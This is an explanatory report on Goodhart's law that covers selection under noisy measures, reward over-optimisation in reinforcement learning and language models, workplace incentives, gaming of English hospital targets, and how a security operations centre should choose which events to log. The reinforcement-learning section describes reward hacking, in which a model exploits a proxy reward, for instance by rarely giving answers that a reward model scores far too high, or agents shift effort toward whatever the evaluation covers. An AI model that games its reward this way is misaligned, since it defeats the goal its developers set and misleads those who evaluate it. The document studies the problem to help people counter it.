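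Even so, definitions based on a limit can be misleading. In the recording-fault example, a company that raises its threshold past 10 keeps only faulty variants, and among those, scores rise with ability again. Mean ability is 2.37 among variants scoring above 12. By the 2025 definitions, this example has no Goodhart effect, although a company that stops at 5 gains nothing from its selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw a similar fall and recovery in numerical calculations with another skewed distribution, the log-normal, though they couldn't prove it. A manager needs to know how the goal changes over the range of pressure that the organisation will apply.

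### When poor performers have the largest errors

So far the error has had nothing to do with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption. In their first case, goal and error both follow bell curves, and c is the covariance between them, which is positive if able candidates tend to have scores that are too high. For a high threshold m,

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (σ_G² + c) / (σ_G² + σ_ε² + 2c)

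With variances of 1 for the goal and 0.5 for the error, mean ability is about 67% of the threshold when their covariance c is 0. It falls to 62% when c = 0.3 and rises to 78% when c = −0.3. A negative covariance helps because high ability then tends to come with low error, so a candidate needs more ability to reach the threshold.

This result assumes that the goal varies more than the error. If the error has a variance of 4 and c is −1.5, mean ability falls by 0.25 for each unit the threshold rises. But that measure correlates negatively with the goal from the start, so anyone who checked a random sample would notice.

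Their second case has a worse result. The goal cannot fall below zero, and errors tend to be larger the closer it gets to zero. Something similar could happen if the suppliers with the worst security put the most effort into answering security questionnaires. In the simplest version, mean G above a high threshold m is roughly 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter error tail. With a threshold of 10, mean G is about 0.01 for b = 3 and about 0.001 for b = 4, compared with 1 for a random choice. This is the strong form, and a lighter tail lowers mean G further because a large error becomes a surer sign of a very low goal.

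El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an even more awkward case, in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal. The selected candidates' average goal value still falls without limit as selection gets stricter, because the error's tail is slightly heavier for worse candidates. An auditor who compared the mean and variance of the errors for good and bad candidates would find nothing wrong. A better check is to assess the goal directly for the very highest scorers, even if that is expensive and covers only a few of them.

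### Stopping a training run early

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. As training optimises an imperfect reward more strongly, performance on the true goal may rise and then fall, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested how often this happens in small artificial worlds such as grids, trees and random networks of states.

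For each world they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending in increasing amounts of the other. They then optimised the agent's behaviour for each proxy at increasing levels of pressure, which they varied by changing how strictly the agent had to prefer the best-scoring action. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell as the pressure increased. This shows that the effect is neither rare nor universal, but the share depends on how they drew the rewards, so it is not an estimate for commercial AI systems.

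The explanation is geometric. One can describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state. Each possible behaviour is then a point in a flat-sided region, and a reward is a direction in the same space.

A two-dimensional version is easier to picture. A walker wants to get as far north as possible, but has a faulty compass that points 60° east of north. The walker starts in the south-west corner of a triangular yard, whose other corners are 100 metres to the north and 100 metres to the east. The walker follows the compass and reaches the diagonal fence 37 metres north of the start. The only way to make more progress in the compass's direction is to turn south-east along the fence, so the walker ends up in the eastern corner, no further north than at the start. If the compass were off by only 30°, the walker would reach the fence 63 metres north of the start and then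 follow it north-west to the northern corner.

Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop training, which requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Under this rule, training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the gain from a unit step straight in the proxy's direction.

The sine comes from considering the worst case. Each metre walked at an angle φ to the compass direction gains cos φ metres in that direction. If north might be up to θ away from where the compass points, the step could lead south whenever φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. Along the fence, the walker gains only 0.26 metres per metre walked. This is less than sin 60° (0.87), so the rule stops the walker at the fence with 37 metres gained. It is also less than sin 30° (0.5), so the rule also stops the walker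 with the better compass, who misses out on another 37 metres that would have been safe.

The experiments had the same trade-off. The rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. The rule isn't guaranteed to prevent a fall if the real angle is larger than θ. A developer could estimate the angle by having experts judge a sample of behaviour. Stopping this early makes sense where a fall in the true goal would be dangerous, but elsewhere it may lose more reward than it saves.

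For language models, the best-known early evidence is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They trained reward models, which predict how a judge would score an answer, to imitate a "gold standard" reward, then optimised a language model to score well on the imitation. According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary, the gold-standard score rose and then fell, and it fell more gently with larger reward models and more training data.

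Developers often limit the pressure with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a 2024 proof by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso that this can fail if the reward has a heavy tail. A model can then always find some behaviour that earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward with little penalty while achieving little of the goal. For example, it can very rarely give an answer that receives an enormous erroneous score and behave normally the rest of the time. Majka and El-Mhamdi showed in 2025 that the tail alone does not determine whether the penalty fails, because its link with the goal can change which errors do the most harm.

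### Paying for the part one can measure

Employees, unlike model variants, have several things to do at once. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well. In their model, a worker divides attention between a task the employer can measure and one the employer can't. The worker cares only about the total amount of work, and is happy to do a certain amount without extra pay.

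Suppose a SOC analyst willingly works eight hours a day. Investigating attacks and closing tickets are both essential, so let the value of a day be the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. On a fixed wage, the analyst doesn't mind how the day is divided and will spend four hours on each task if asked, which gives a value of 16. If the manager starts paying per ticket, only the hours spent closing tickets earn money. The analyst may now work ten hours, but spends all of them closing tickets, so the value of the day is zero.

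Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage is best whenever the unmeasured task is essential in this sense. Measuring the other task more accurately does not help, because pay based on an accurate ticket count still doesn't reward investigation.

In less extreme cases, some incentive is worthwhile. If the measure is accurate and the worker continues to do both tasks, the best bonus for an hour of measured work is the value of that hour minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose an hour of tickets is worth £30 and an hour of investigation is worth £50. If an extra hour on tickets displaces half an hour of investigation, the bonus should be £5. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −£20, so the manager should not encourage ticket closing. If the tasks support each other, and an extra hour on tickets leads to an extra 0.2 hours of investigation, the bonus should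 be £40. If the worker dislikes risk, noise in the measure reduces these bonuses.

Some real contracts fit the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that McDonald's and Burger King franchisees, who benefit from the long-term value of their restaurants, kept at least 90% of sales. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives, perhaps because a strong incentive for sales would have led them to neglect upkeep and reputation. Other theories could explain the same pattern.

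An employer can also divide the tasks differently. In the model, it is better to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. Inspecting quality also helps, and factories that pay by the piece often do it.

These remedies depend on workers who do some unmeasured work willingly. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* describes how AI agents also shift effort towards whatever the evaluation covers. A training run has no equivalent of the fixed wage to protect against this, because a model learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every output.

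### Hospital targets in England

By this reasoning, the waiting-time targets that the British government set for English hospitals in the 2000s should have gone badly. Many essential parts of medicine are hard to measure, and the incentives were strong. From 2001 the government published a "star rating" for each health organisation, based on about 50 kinds of target, and managers who missed the main ones risked losing their jobs. Critics called the system "targets and terror". The longest permitted wait for planned hospital treatment fell in steps from 18 months in 2000 to 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want*.

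The reported figures improved greatly. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares them before and after the ratings, and with the rest of the UK, which had no such regime. In 2002, 23% of patients in accident and emergency (A&E) departments stayed longer than four hours, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than 12 months for planned admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

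Bevan and Hood also collected evidence that some of the reported improvement was false. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96% of A&E patients were within the four-hour limit, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been. A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Auditors spot-checked 41 hospital trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could treat them in time, and others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

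In the worst example, a hospital's eye clinic met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody had audited the data systematically.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues addressed part of that question in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2007) by comparing the change in English waits with the change in Scotland, which had a similar health service but no such targets. This removes trends that the two countries shared. According to a summary by the Office of Health Economics (2016), the share of English patients waiting more than six months fell by about 6 or 7 percentage points relative to Scotland, and a follow-up paper found no harm to quality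 as measured by deaths and readmissions.

The University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?* reports that shorter waits fell as well. This suggests that most hospitals did not meet the target simply by treating people near the limit first and making everyone else wait longer. However, deaths and readmissions are fairly crude signs of quality, and would not have shown the damage at the eye clinic.

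### Did the four-hour target save lives?

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined whether the A&E target improved patients' health. They had no data from before the target and no region without it for comparison, so they used the pattern it left in recorded waiting times. Across 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013, an unusually large number of patients left A&E just before four hours. The target affected waits between three hours and six hours forty minutes, so the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the waits outside that range and used it to estimate what the waits inside it would have been without the target.

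The target shortened waits in that range by 21 minutes on average. Patients whose waits it reduced from over four hours to under four hours waited an average of 59 minutes less. The target also distorted medical decisions. Admissions rose by about 12%, but the amount of inpatient treatment did not rise significantly, which suggests that doctors admitted some patients mainly to end their measured wait.

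Deaths within 30 days nevertheless fell by 14% among the affected patients, or about 0.4 percentage points. After a year the reduction was about 3%. Total treatment costs over 30 days rose by about 5%. Assuming the benefit lasted a year, Gruber and colleagues estimated the cost at $43,000 per year of life saved.

Two comparisons between groups of patients suggest that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, lowered the death rate. Patients with more severe conditions had larger cuts in waiting time but no larger rise in admissions, and their death rates fell the most. When hospital wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but about the same cut in waiting time, and the fall in deaths hardly changed.

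The study's main weakness is its assumption that the patients whom staff hurried through were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. The patients' ages and predicted risk of death were consistent with this. Their medical histories were slightly worse than expected, which would, if anything, make the estimated benefit too small. The study also covers only the immediate effect of the deadline, with staffing and equipment held constant. It measured time from when patients entered the department, so it would not have counted time in an ambulance outside.

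### Why it held up

Waiting in A&E is itself harmful, so a hospital that shortens the wait usually helps the patient, whatever its motive. The trade news site HealthExec reports a study of more than 5 million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival. The study found only an association, but it fits Gruber and colleagues' results.

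Faking A&E times also seems to have been less common than faking ambulance times, at least in later years. Gruber and colleagues checked whether the last digits of the recorded waits were evenly spread, as they should be if nobody is adjusting them, and concluded that fewer than 1% of records were likely to be miscoded. In 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, and missing it could mean a fine of about $300 for each late patient. If these hospitals could easily have altered their records, many presumably would have. These data come from years after Bevan and Hood's, so they don't rule out faking in the early figures.

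The ambulance figures were easier to adjust. Trusts disagreed about when to start the clock and which calls were life-threatening, and the share of calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

Agreement about the goal may also have helped, because doctors who already wanted shorter waits had less reason to look for a way round the target. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) suggests that targets may work where people widely agree that performance needs to improve.

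Holmstrom and Milgrom's model helps explain the difference between A&E and the eye clinic. Treating an emergency patient sooner is part of treating that patient well, so the measured and unmeasured tasks mostly overlapped. At the eye clinic, each new-patient appointment could replace a follow-up, so the target displaced essential work almost one for one.

The pass-or-fail design caused some of the distortion. The King's Fund, a health think tank, describes a spike in admissions as patients approached the four-hour mark, and reports that NHS England hoped a target for the average wait would smooth it out. An average also gives staff a reason to keep attending to someone who has already waited five hours. But faulty records distort an average more. If a clerk forgets to log one patient out for three days, a pass-or-fail count is wrong by one patient, while the day's average for a department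 that sees 200 patients rises by more than 20 minutes.

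## Choosing which security events to log

Most of what a SOC records will never become a target, so choosing what to log is mainly a matter of usefulness and cost. For each source of logs it is considering, a SOC can work through eight steps:

1. Name the attack to detect or the question to answer.
2. Name the decision that the record could change.
3. Find the event that would reveal the attack.
4. Check how detailed the record is and how many versions of the attack it shows.
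5. Price the collection and the attention it will take up.
6. Decide how long to keep the record and who may read it.
7. Write an entry in the logging plan.
8. Test the entry with a simulated attack.

Starting at step 3, with a list of everything the software can record, gives no reason to leave anything out, because nearly any record could be useful for something.

### From an attack to an event

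Suppose a SOC is worried about intruders keeping their access to a Windows server. An intruder can do this by creating a scheduled task, which runs a program at set times, so that the intruder's program starts again even if somebody stops it. ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, has an entry for this. "An intruder creates a scheduled task on a server" is specific enough for step 1, but "malware" is too vague because it doesn't describe a particular event.

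The record of a suspicious task could change two decisions. If it reaches the SOC within minutes and raises an alert, the SOC can disconnect the server. Even if it raises no alert, the SOC can use it in an investigation three months later to decide which servers to rebuild, as long as the record still exists.

Choosing which event to log is hard for scheduled tasks, because administrators and software updates create them all the time. MITRE's researchers call a technique ambiguous when the usual records show what happened but not whether anyone meant harm. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Minimum Telemetry Requirements* gives a workflow for such techniques, which starts by listing the harmless and malicious uses, then identifies activity that separates the two, and finally looks for logs that show this activity. A new scheduled task is weak evidence of an attack by itself. The evidence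 is stronger if the account that created the task had never created one on that server before, and the task runs a program from a temporary folder.

The next step is to remove every source and field that contributes little, before testing the rest with simulated attacks. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) explains that some sources technically show the behaviour, but too unreliably, noisily or late to be useful. The researchers therefore kept a source only if it could help distinguish malicious activity from harmless activity well enough to justify the cost of collecting it.

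### Counting the ways to carry out an attack

Many SOCs display their coverage as a coloured grid of ATT&CK techniques, in which green means "covered". *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) points out that two organisations can both show a technique in green but differ greatly in their ability to detect it. For example, an intruder can create a scheduled task with the scripting tool PowerShell, with the command-line program schtasks.exe, from an XML file, or by editing the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. A rule that detects only the use of schtasks.exe will miss the other three methods.

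Feffer's remedy is to count the distinct ways of carrying out a technique. If there are eight and the SOC's rules can detect two, coverage is 2/8. This is clearly better than a green square, but it depends on a catalogue of known ways, which MITRE built from published examples and tests with the help of a language model, so an unpublished ninth way would not lower the score.

The count also doesn't measure how good each detection is. Feffer scores this separately, by how hard the signal is to evade and how well it distinguishes malicious from harmless activity. A signal can score well on one and poorly on the other. For example, a file name that only one piece of malware uses is a precise signal, but the attacker can change it in seconds.

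### MITRE's seven scores

Often several sources could reveal the same attack, and the SOC cannot afford them all. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Telemetry Confidence Scoring* offers seven scores for comparing them:

| Score | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (1–4) | Detail in each record | Little more than that something happened | Unique identifiers that link it to other records |
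| Noise (1–5) | Volume of events | Unmanageable without filtering | Very few events, almost all of them abnormal |
| Timeliness (1–5) | Delay before analysts can use the record | Days | Almost none |
| Context (1–5) | Help in judging whether an attack is under way | None | Enough to be conclusive |
| Coverage (1–5) | Share of techniques, and of ways to carry them out, that the source shows | Under 20% | 80% or more |
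| Robustness (1–5) | Difficulty of evading or faking the traces | Names the attacker can easily change | Traces the attack can hardly avoid leaving |
| Cost (optional) | Whatever the organisation decides | Its own scale | Its own scale |

The scorer rates fidelity, noise and timeliness once, because they depend mostly on the source. Context, coverage and robustness depend on the attack, so the scorer rates them for each relevant technique and takes an average. The six scores add up to a total between 6 and 29. Cunningham and Feffer left cost out of the total because it varies so much between organisations.

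Adding up the scores allows a high score in one column to make up for a fatal weakness in another. For example, a source that scores 5 on everything except robustness, where it scores 1, gets a total of 26. A source that scores 4 in all six columns gets 24. The first source ranks higher, although an intruder could evade it by renaming a file.

The total also ignores overlap between sources. The Center's *Credential Access and Abuse* covers the theft and use of login details. Its top two sources, tied at 26.5, are endpoint detection and response (EDR), which is security software that runs on individual computers, and Sysmon, a free Microsoft monitoring tool. Both entries cover programs reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. Microsoft's alerts about suspicious cloud sign-ins come third, with 26.4. A SOC that chose only the top two would record the same theft twice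 and could still miss an intruder signing in with the stolen password. The Center warns that theft and use require different tools. The 0.1-point gap is surely too small to matter, because the scores rest on judgement and the researchers used an AI model to extend their scoring to whole groups of techniques.

For lateral movement, an intruder's spread from one computer to others, the Center's *Lateral Movement* ranks EDR and Sysmon well ahead of the logs built into Windows. TrustedSec's *Building a Detection Foundation* describes a ransomware case in which the endpoint tools weren't working. The investigation succeeded because a server that the attackers had used to distribute their tools had a built-in Windows record of access to shared folders. The record showed more than a hundred systems the attackers had touched, and which of those had received encryption software. That event is not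 among the Center's top ten for lateral movement. The robustness score covers how hard it is to avoid or fake a trace, but not how hard it is to switch off the tool that records it.

Rare attacks can drop out of the ranking too. According to the Center's *Use Case Telemetry Confidence Scoring*, the researchers sometimes excluded sources relevant to fewer than 40% of the techniques in a group. An excluded source might be the only one that records a particular technique.

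The totals are a reasonable way to cut forty candidate sources to ten. After that, it is better to read the six scores separately and ask what each source would add to those already running. The average total would be a bad target because a team could raise it by switching off its lower-scoring logs.

### What a record is worth

None of these scores includes how likely the attack is or how much the SOC would gain by seeing it. The value of a piece of information is how much better someone can expect to do with it than without it. Say an intruder has been on one of two servers, and rebuilding a server costs $10,000. Without a log, the company rebuilds both. A log that identifies the compromised server saves $10,000. If company policy is to rebuild both anyway, even a detailed log is worth nothing for this decision.

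The following case is invented. A company thinks it has a 5% chance of a serious intrusion each year. A new log source would raise the chance of catching the intrusion early by 30 percentage points, perhaps from 40% to 70%, and early detection saves $2 million on average. The expected benefit per year is

0.05 × 0.30 × $2,000,000 = $30,000

Loading the records into the system that searches them and raises alerts (ingestion) costs $20,000 a year. The new rule also produces two false alerts a day, each taking $50 of an analyst's time, which adds 2 × 365 × $50 = $36,500 a year. The total cost is $56,500, so alerting on this source loses the company $26,500 a year.

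The company could instead put the records in cold storage, which is cheap but slow to search, and open them only after an intrusion. This costs $5,000 a year. If the records save $200,000 per intrusion investigated, because investigators can tell which machines are clean, the expected benefit is

0.05 × $200,000 = $10,000

Keeping the log is therefore worth $5,000 a year after costs, although alerting on it is not worth doing.

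Few companies know their risk of intrusion to within a few percentage points, so the break-even values are more useful than the totals. Storage is worth its cost if the yearly risk is above 2.5%, but alerting only if it is above about 9.4%. At a risk of 5%, alerting would be worth its cost if the rule were improved to raise fewer than 200 false alerts a year without missing more attacks. The 30-point improvement is probably the least certain number, and simulated attacks are the best way to check it. A company may reasonably pay more than the expected benefit if a $2 million loss would bankrupt it.

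Another option is to ingest only part of the log. Suppose the records of changes to administrators' accounts cost $2,000 to ingest, produce one false alert a week and provide 10 of the 30 points. They would bring in $10,000 and cost $4,600, including the cost of the false alerts.

### A thousand false alerts for ten real ones

In the invented case, false alerts cost more than ingestion. This can easily happen, because attacks are so rare among the events a SOC records. Say the systems record a million events a day, of which 10 are malicious, and a rule flags 99% of the malicious events and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it produces

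- 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 true alerts
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

Only about 1% of the alerts are real. Reading them all at twelve minutes each would take about 200 hours, or a day's work for 25 analysts.

When attacks are rare, a rule that is "99% accurate" can be wrong about most of its alerts. Many people overlook how rare attacks are and expect 99% of the alerts to be right, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would add one true alert every ten days. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would reduce false alerts to 10 a day, and about half of all alerts would then be real.

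*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through a similar example for a small network with two intrusions a day. The network produces a million records a day, which form 100,000 events of ten records each. For two thirds of its alerts to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could raise a false alarm for only about one event in 100,000. With one false alarm per 1,000 events, only 2% of its alerts would be real. Axelsson also reviewed published test results, in which several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Those products are long out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any detector.

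It is less certain how many false alerts people will tolerate. Axelsson thought operators would stop trusting a system well before half of its alerts were false, but he found no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of places like power stations and paper mills. If Axelsson is right, the $50 per false alert in the invented case is too low, because a noisy source also makes analysts less careful with alerts from every other source.

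If the SOC raises an alert only when two rules of this quality flag the same event, and the rules' mistakes are independent, false alerts fall from 1,000 a day to about one, while true alerts stay close to 10. In practice the mistakes will overlap more than that. For example, an administrator making an emergency repair at 3 a.m. may well set off both rules.

A SOC also does not need to catch every malicious event. If the 10 events all belong to one intrusion, noticing any of them may be enough. A stricter rule that caught each event only 50% of the time would miss all 10 in about one in 1,000 intrusions, again assuming independence. The lower detection rate per event is worth accepting if the stricter rule removes most of the false alerts.

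### The official lists

A SOC can use two sets of government advice as a starting point. The first is *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* (2024), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with partners from eight other countries. For an ordinary office network, it ranks 16 kinds of system by how likely attackers are to target them and how much damage an attack would do. Critical systems and valuable data come first, followed by anything that faces the internet and then the servers that manage identities. Users' computers are tenth and email servers fourteenth.

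The second, *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* (2025), is more detailed, going down to individual event numbers. A SOC loads logs into a SIEM (security information and event management) platform to search them and raise alerts. The priority list starts with EDR logs, followed by logs from network devices and then from the Windows servers that check logins.

Users' computers are tenth on the 2024 list, while the software that monitors them is first on the 2025 list, because the 2024 list ranks systems by how much they matter and the 2025 list ranks records by how useful they are in a SIEM. A SOC using both would probably ingest EDR records from its critical servers before those from its laptops. Unlike MITRE's scores, neither list starts from a particular attack, so a SOC still has to do steps 1 and 2 itself. The agencies say this too, and describe the 2025 order as a starting point for a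 typical organisation.

The later guidance is firmer about cost. The agencies "discourage logging for the sake of logging" and tell organisations to assess each source's purpose, priority, volume and analytical value. They also distinguish collecting logs centrally from ingesting them into the SIEM, and strongly advise against storing everything in the SIEM. The invented case showed the same distinction, since the log was worth keeping but not worth alerting on. The Western Australian government's *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, published by WA SOC, similarly recommends checking high-volume network traffic before ingesting it, so that records of activity such as video streaming don't fill the system.

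### Questions nobody has asked yet

The procedure is weak because it starts from a known attack, and some of the attacks that matter most will be new. A SOC can't go back and record an event it missed, though it can later delete records it doesn't need.

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China got into Microsoft's cloud email service and read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, which let them forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the first victim to notice was the State Department, which had about 60,000 emails stolen.

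State's SOC had written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that looked for applications behaving unusually in MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. The SOC could not have written the rule for this particular attack, which relied on a flaw that nobody at Microsoft knew about, but the hackers had to open the mail however they got in. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later imitated the theft and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving records in this log.

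Few other victims had the log, because Microsoft included it only in a premium licence. Microsoft switched it on for victims once it had identified them, but couldn't supply earlier records because it had never collected them. Microsoft first told one of these victims, the US Commerce Department, that the theft of its data happened on 21 June, but audit logs Microsoft provided later showed access from 6 June. British victims also lacked the premium logs, which made it hard for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to check what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

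Similarly, Microsoft had no logs showing how or when the hackers stole the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including one involving a quantum computer and another involving an insider, but still did not know the answer nine months after the discovery.

This is good evidence for keeping more logs than present questions require, but weaker evidence for alerting on more events. The Board pointed out that buying the log would not have been enough. It heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to. State's rules drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access, so State had in effect done the first three steps. The rule had raised false alerts before, and the June alerts could have been normal activity. State caught the hackers because someone investigated anyway. An analyst whose bonus depended on closing tickets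 might not have investigated. The Board was also reviewing a case in which the log helped, and did not count the organisations that had paid for it for years and found nothing.

The Commerce Department's experience is more relevant to a SOC with a small budget. Stored logs would have shown what the hackers opened and when they started, even if nobody there had been reading the logs.

Keeping everything is not realistic. According to a research abstract published by SANS, a security training organisation, most organisations lack the storage, processing power and staff to sustain full packet capture (saving the complete contents of network traffic). A sensible compromise is to keep the records that would help with almost any intrusion: who logged in and from where, what they opened or copied, and what they changed. Investigators nearly always need this information, so a SOC can decide to log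 it without knowing what kind of attack to expect.

### Retention and access

Logs can't help an investigation if the system has already overwritten them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that default retention periods are often too short, because an organisation can take up to 18 months to discover an incident. In the Microsoft case, the company based its published start date of 15 May on logs with a standard retention of 30 days, and the Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier.

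The Board recommended that cloud providers keep customers' access logs for at least six months by default and not charge extra for them. It also recommended that they keep records of access to each signing key for as long as the key is in use and at least two years afterwards. The stolen key dated from 2016 and still worked in 2023, so under that rule the oldest records would have had to be kept for about nine years.

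A company should keep most logs longer only if the extra months are worth what they cost. Suppose the $5,000 in the invented case covers one year of storage, and another six months would cost $2,500. If the extra months would help with one more intrusion in every ten, they are worth another $1,000 a year, so the company should not pay for them. It might still keep login records for 18 months, since they take up little space and are useful in most investigations. NIST (2023), the US standards agency, includes disposal in its definition of log management, and a logging plan should include a disposal date.

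Logging can also intrude on employees' privacy. The 2025 list includes the web addresses that people type into their browsers and the senders, recipients and subject lines of their emails. These help to trace a fraudulent message, but they can also reveal that an employee is ill or looking for another job. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to get legal advice before logging data from phones that employees own, and to let people see only the logs they need for their work. Limiting access also helps to keep logs accurate, because if managers begin to use login times to judge who works hard, staff will have a reason to distort those times.

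Intruders may want to read logs as well as delete them. The 2024 guidance describes how Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that targets critical infrastructure, searched Windows security logs for successful logins to find out which accounts existed. A large central store of logs is therefore an attractive target, but leaving logs only on the machines that produced them is usually worse, because an intruder who controls a machine can erase its logs. The agencies recommend sending copies promptly to a separate part of the network, encrypting them, backing them up and allowing very few people to change or delete them. The SOC should also get an alert if someone clears a log unexpectedly or a source stops sending records.

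### The plan and the test

A logging plan needs to show why each record exists, so that someone can later decide whether to keep collecting it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's requirements tables list the source, the useful fields, the fields for filtering out harmless activity, and any other logs on which the source depends. The 2024 guidance adds how the organisation will monitor the logs, how long it will keep them and when it will reconsider the choice. It also points to a US federal logging memorandum for the details each record should contain, such as an accurate time and a device identifier. An entry for the scheduled-task example might look like this:

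| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack | An intruder creates a scheduled task on a server to keep access |
| Decisions | Disconnect the server; choose which servers to rebuild |
| Source | Windows security log, event 4698 (scheduled task created) |
| Useful fields | Time, server, account, task name, program the task runs |
| Filter | Known update tasks from approved accounts |
| Dependencies | Auditing switched on; registry records for tasks created by editing the registry |
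| Alert | An account's first task on a server, if the program is in a temporary folder |
| Expected yearly cost | Ingestion, storage and false alerts, each priced separately |
| Retention | 90 days searchable, then cold storage up to 18 months |
| Access | Analysts can read; only two named administrators can delete |
| Owner and review date | A named person; every six months |
| Last test | Date, methods tried, what failed |

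To test this entry, someone creates a harmless task on a test server in each of the known ways. The team then checks whether each record arrived, how long it took, whether the fields were filled in and whether the alert reached a person who knew what to do. The first test will often reveal gaps, which the team should record in the plan. The team needs to repeat the test after major software updates, because a dashboard looks much the same when a log has stopped recording as it does in a month without attacks.

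A successful test shows only that the log can reveal the methods the team tried. Axelsson describes trials run for the US defence research agency DARPA in which detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors. Letting a colleague choose the method without telling the analysts makes the test somewhat more realistic.

Simulated attacks also can't show how many false alerts a rule will raise. To estimate that, the team can run the rule over a month of ordinary records without sending alerts and count what it would have flagged. In the invented case, the team could then replace the guess of two false alerts a day with a measured rate before paying for a year of ingestion.

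## What happened when US agencies were told what to log

A SOC that chooses its own logs can drop any that aren't worth their cost. US federal agencies had much less freedom to do this from 2021 to 2026. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave them a list of events they had to log and how long to keep the records, then graded them on how much of the list they had completed. Most got the lowest grade, and in May 2026 OMB withdrew the list and introduced a different scale.

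### The 2021 memorandum

In September 2019, hackers began a campaign against SolarWinds, a company whose network-management software many agencies used. They hid malicious code in an update, which customers started installing in the spring of 2020. The campaign became known only that December. By then, an agency needed about nine months of logs to find out what the hackers had done.

OMB responded with *Improving the Federal Government’s Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021), better known as M-21-31. It gave each category of log a criticality from 0 to 3, with 0 for the logs most useful in detecting threats. An agency's tier depended on which of these levels it had completed and on whether it met requirements such as accurate timestamps and protection against tampering.

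About three quarters of the entries in OMB's list were in the top two levels, and the retention periods hardly varied, so the levels were little help to agencies in deciding what to do first. Agencies had to keep almost everything for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cold storage. Changes to a spam filter's dictionary, at the lowest level, had the same retention periods as records of what administrators did with their accounts.

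The main exception was full packet capture, which agencies had to keep for only 72 hours. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) questioned whether even this was worth the cost, since an agency was unlikely to detect a breach within that time. An agency could therefore pay to record all its traffic and still delete the relevant packets before it discovered the breach.

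### Three agencies out of 23

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, looked at 23 large civilian agencies. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) gives their positions in August 2023, when all of them should have reached tier 3:

| Tier | Rating | Logs the agency had to have | Deadline | Agencies in this tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not effective | Some or all of the most critical logs missing | None | 17 |
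| 1 | Basic | All logs of the highest criticality | August 2022 | 3 |
| 2 | Intermediate | Those of intermediate criticality as well | February 2023 | 0 |
| 3 | Advanced | All required logs | August 2023 | 3 |

The reasons agencies gave were mostly practical. Seventeen cited limited funding or resources, 17 needed more storage, 12 had technical problems such as old systems, and eight were short of staff for logging. One agency was collecting 7 terabytes of logs a day and would have had to collect 70, or more than 25,000 terabytes a year. Another estimated that it would need over nine years to comply unless it got enough extra money to hire contractors.

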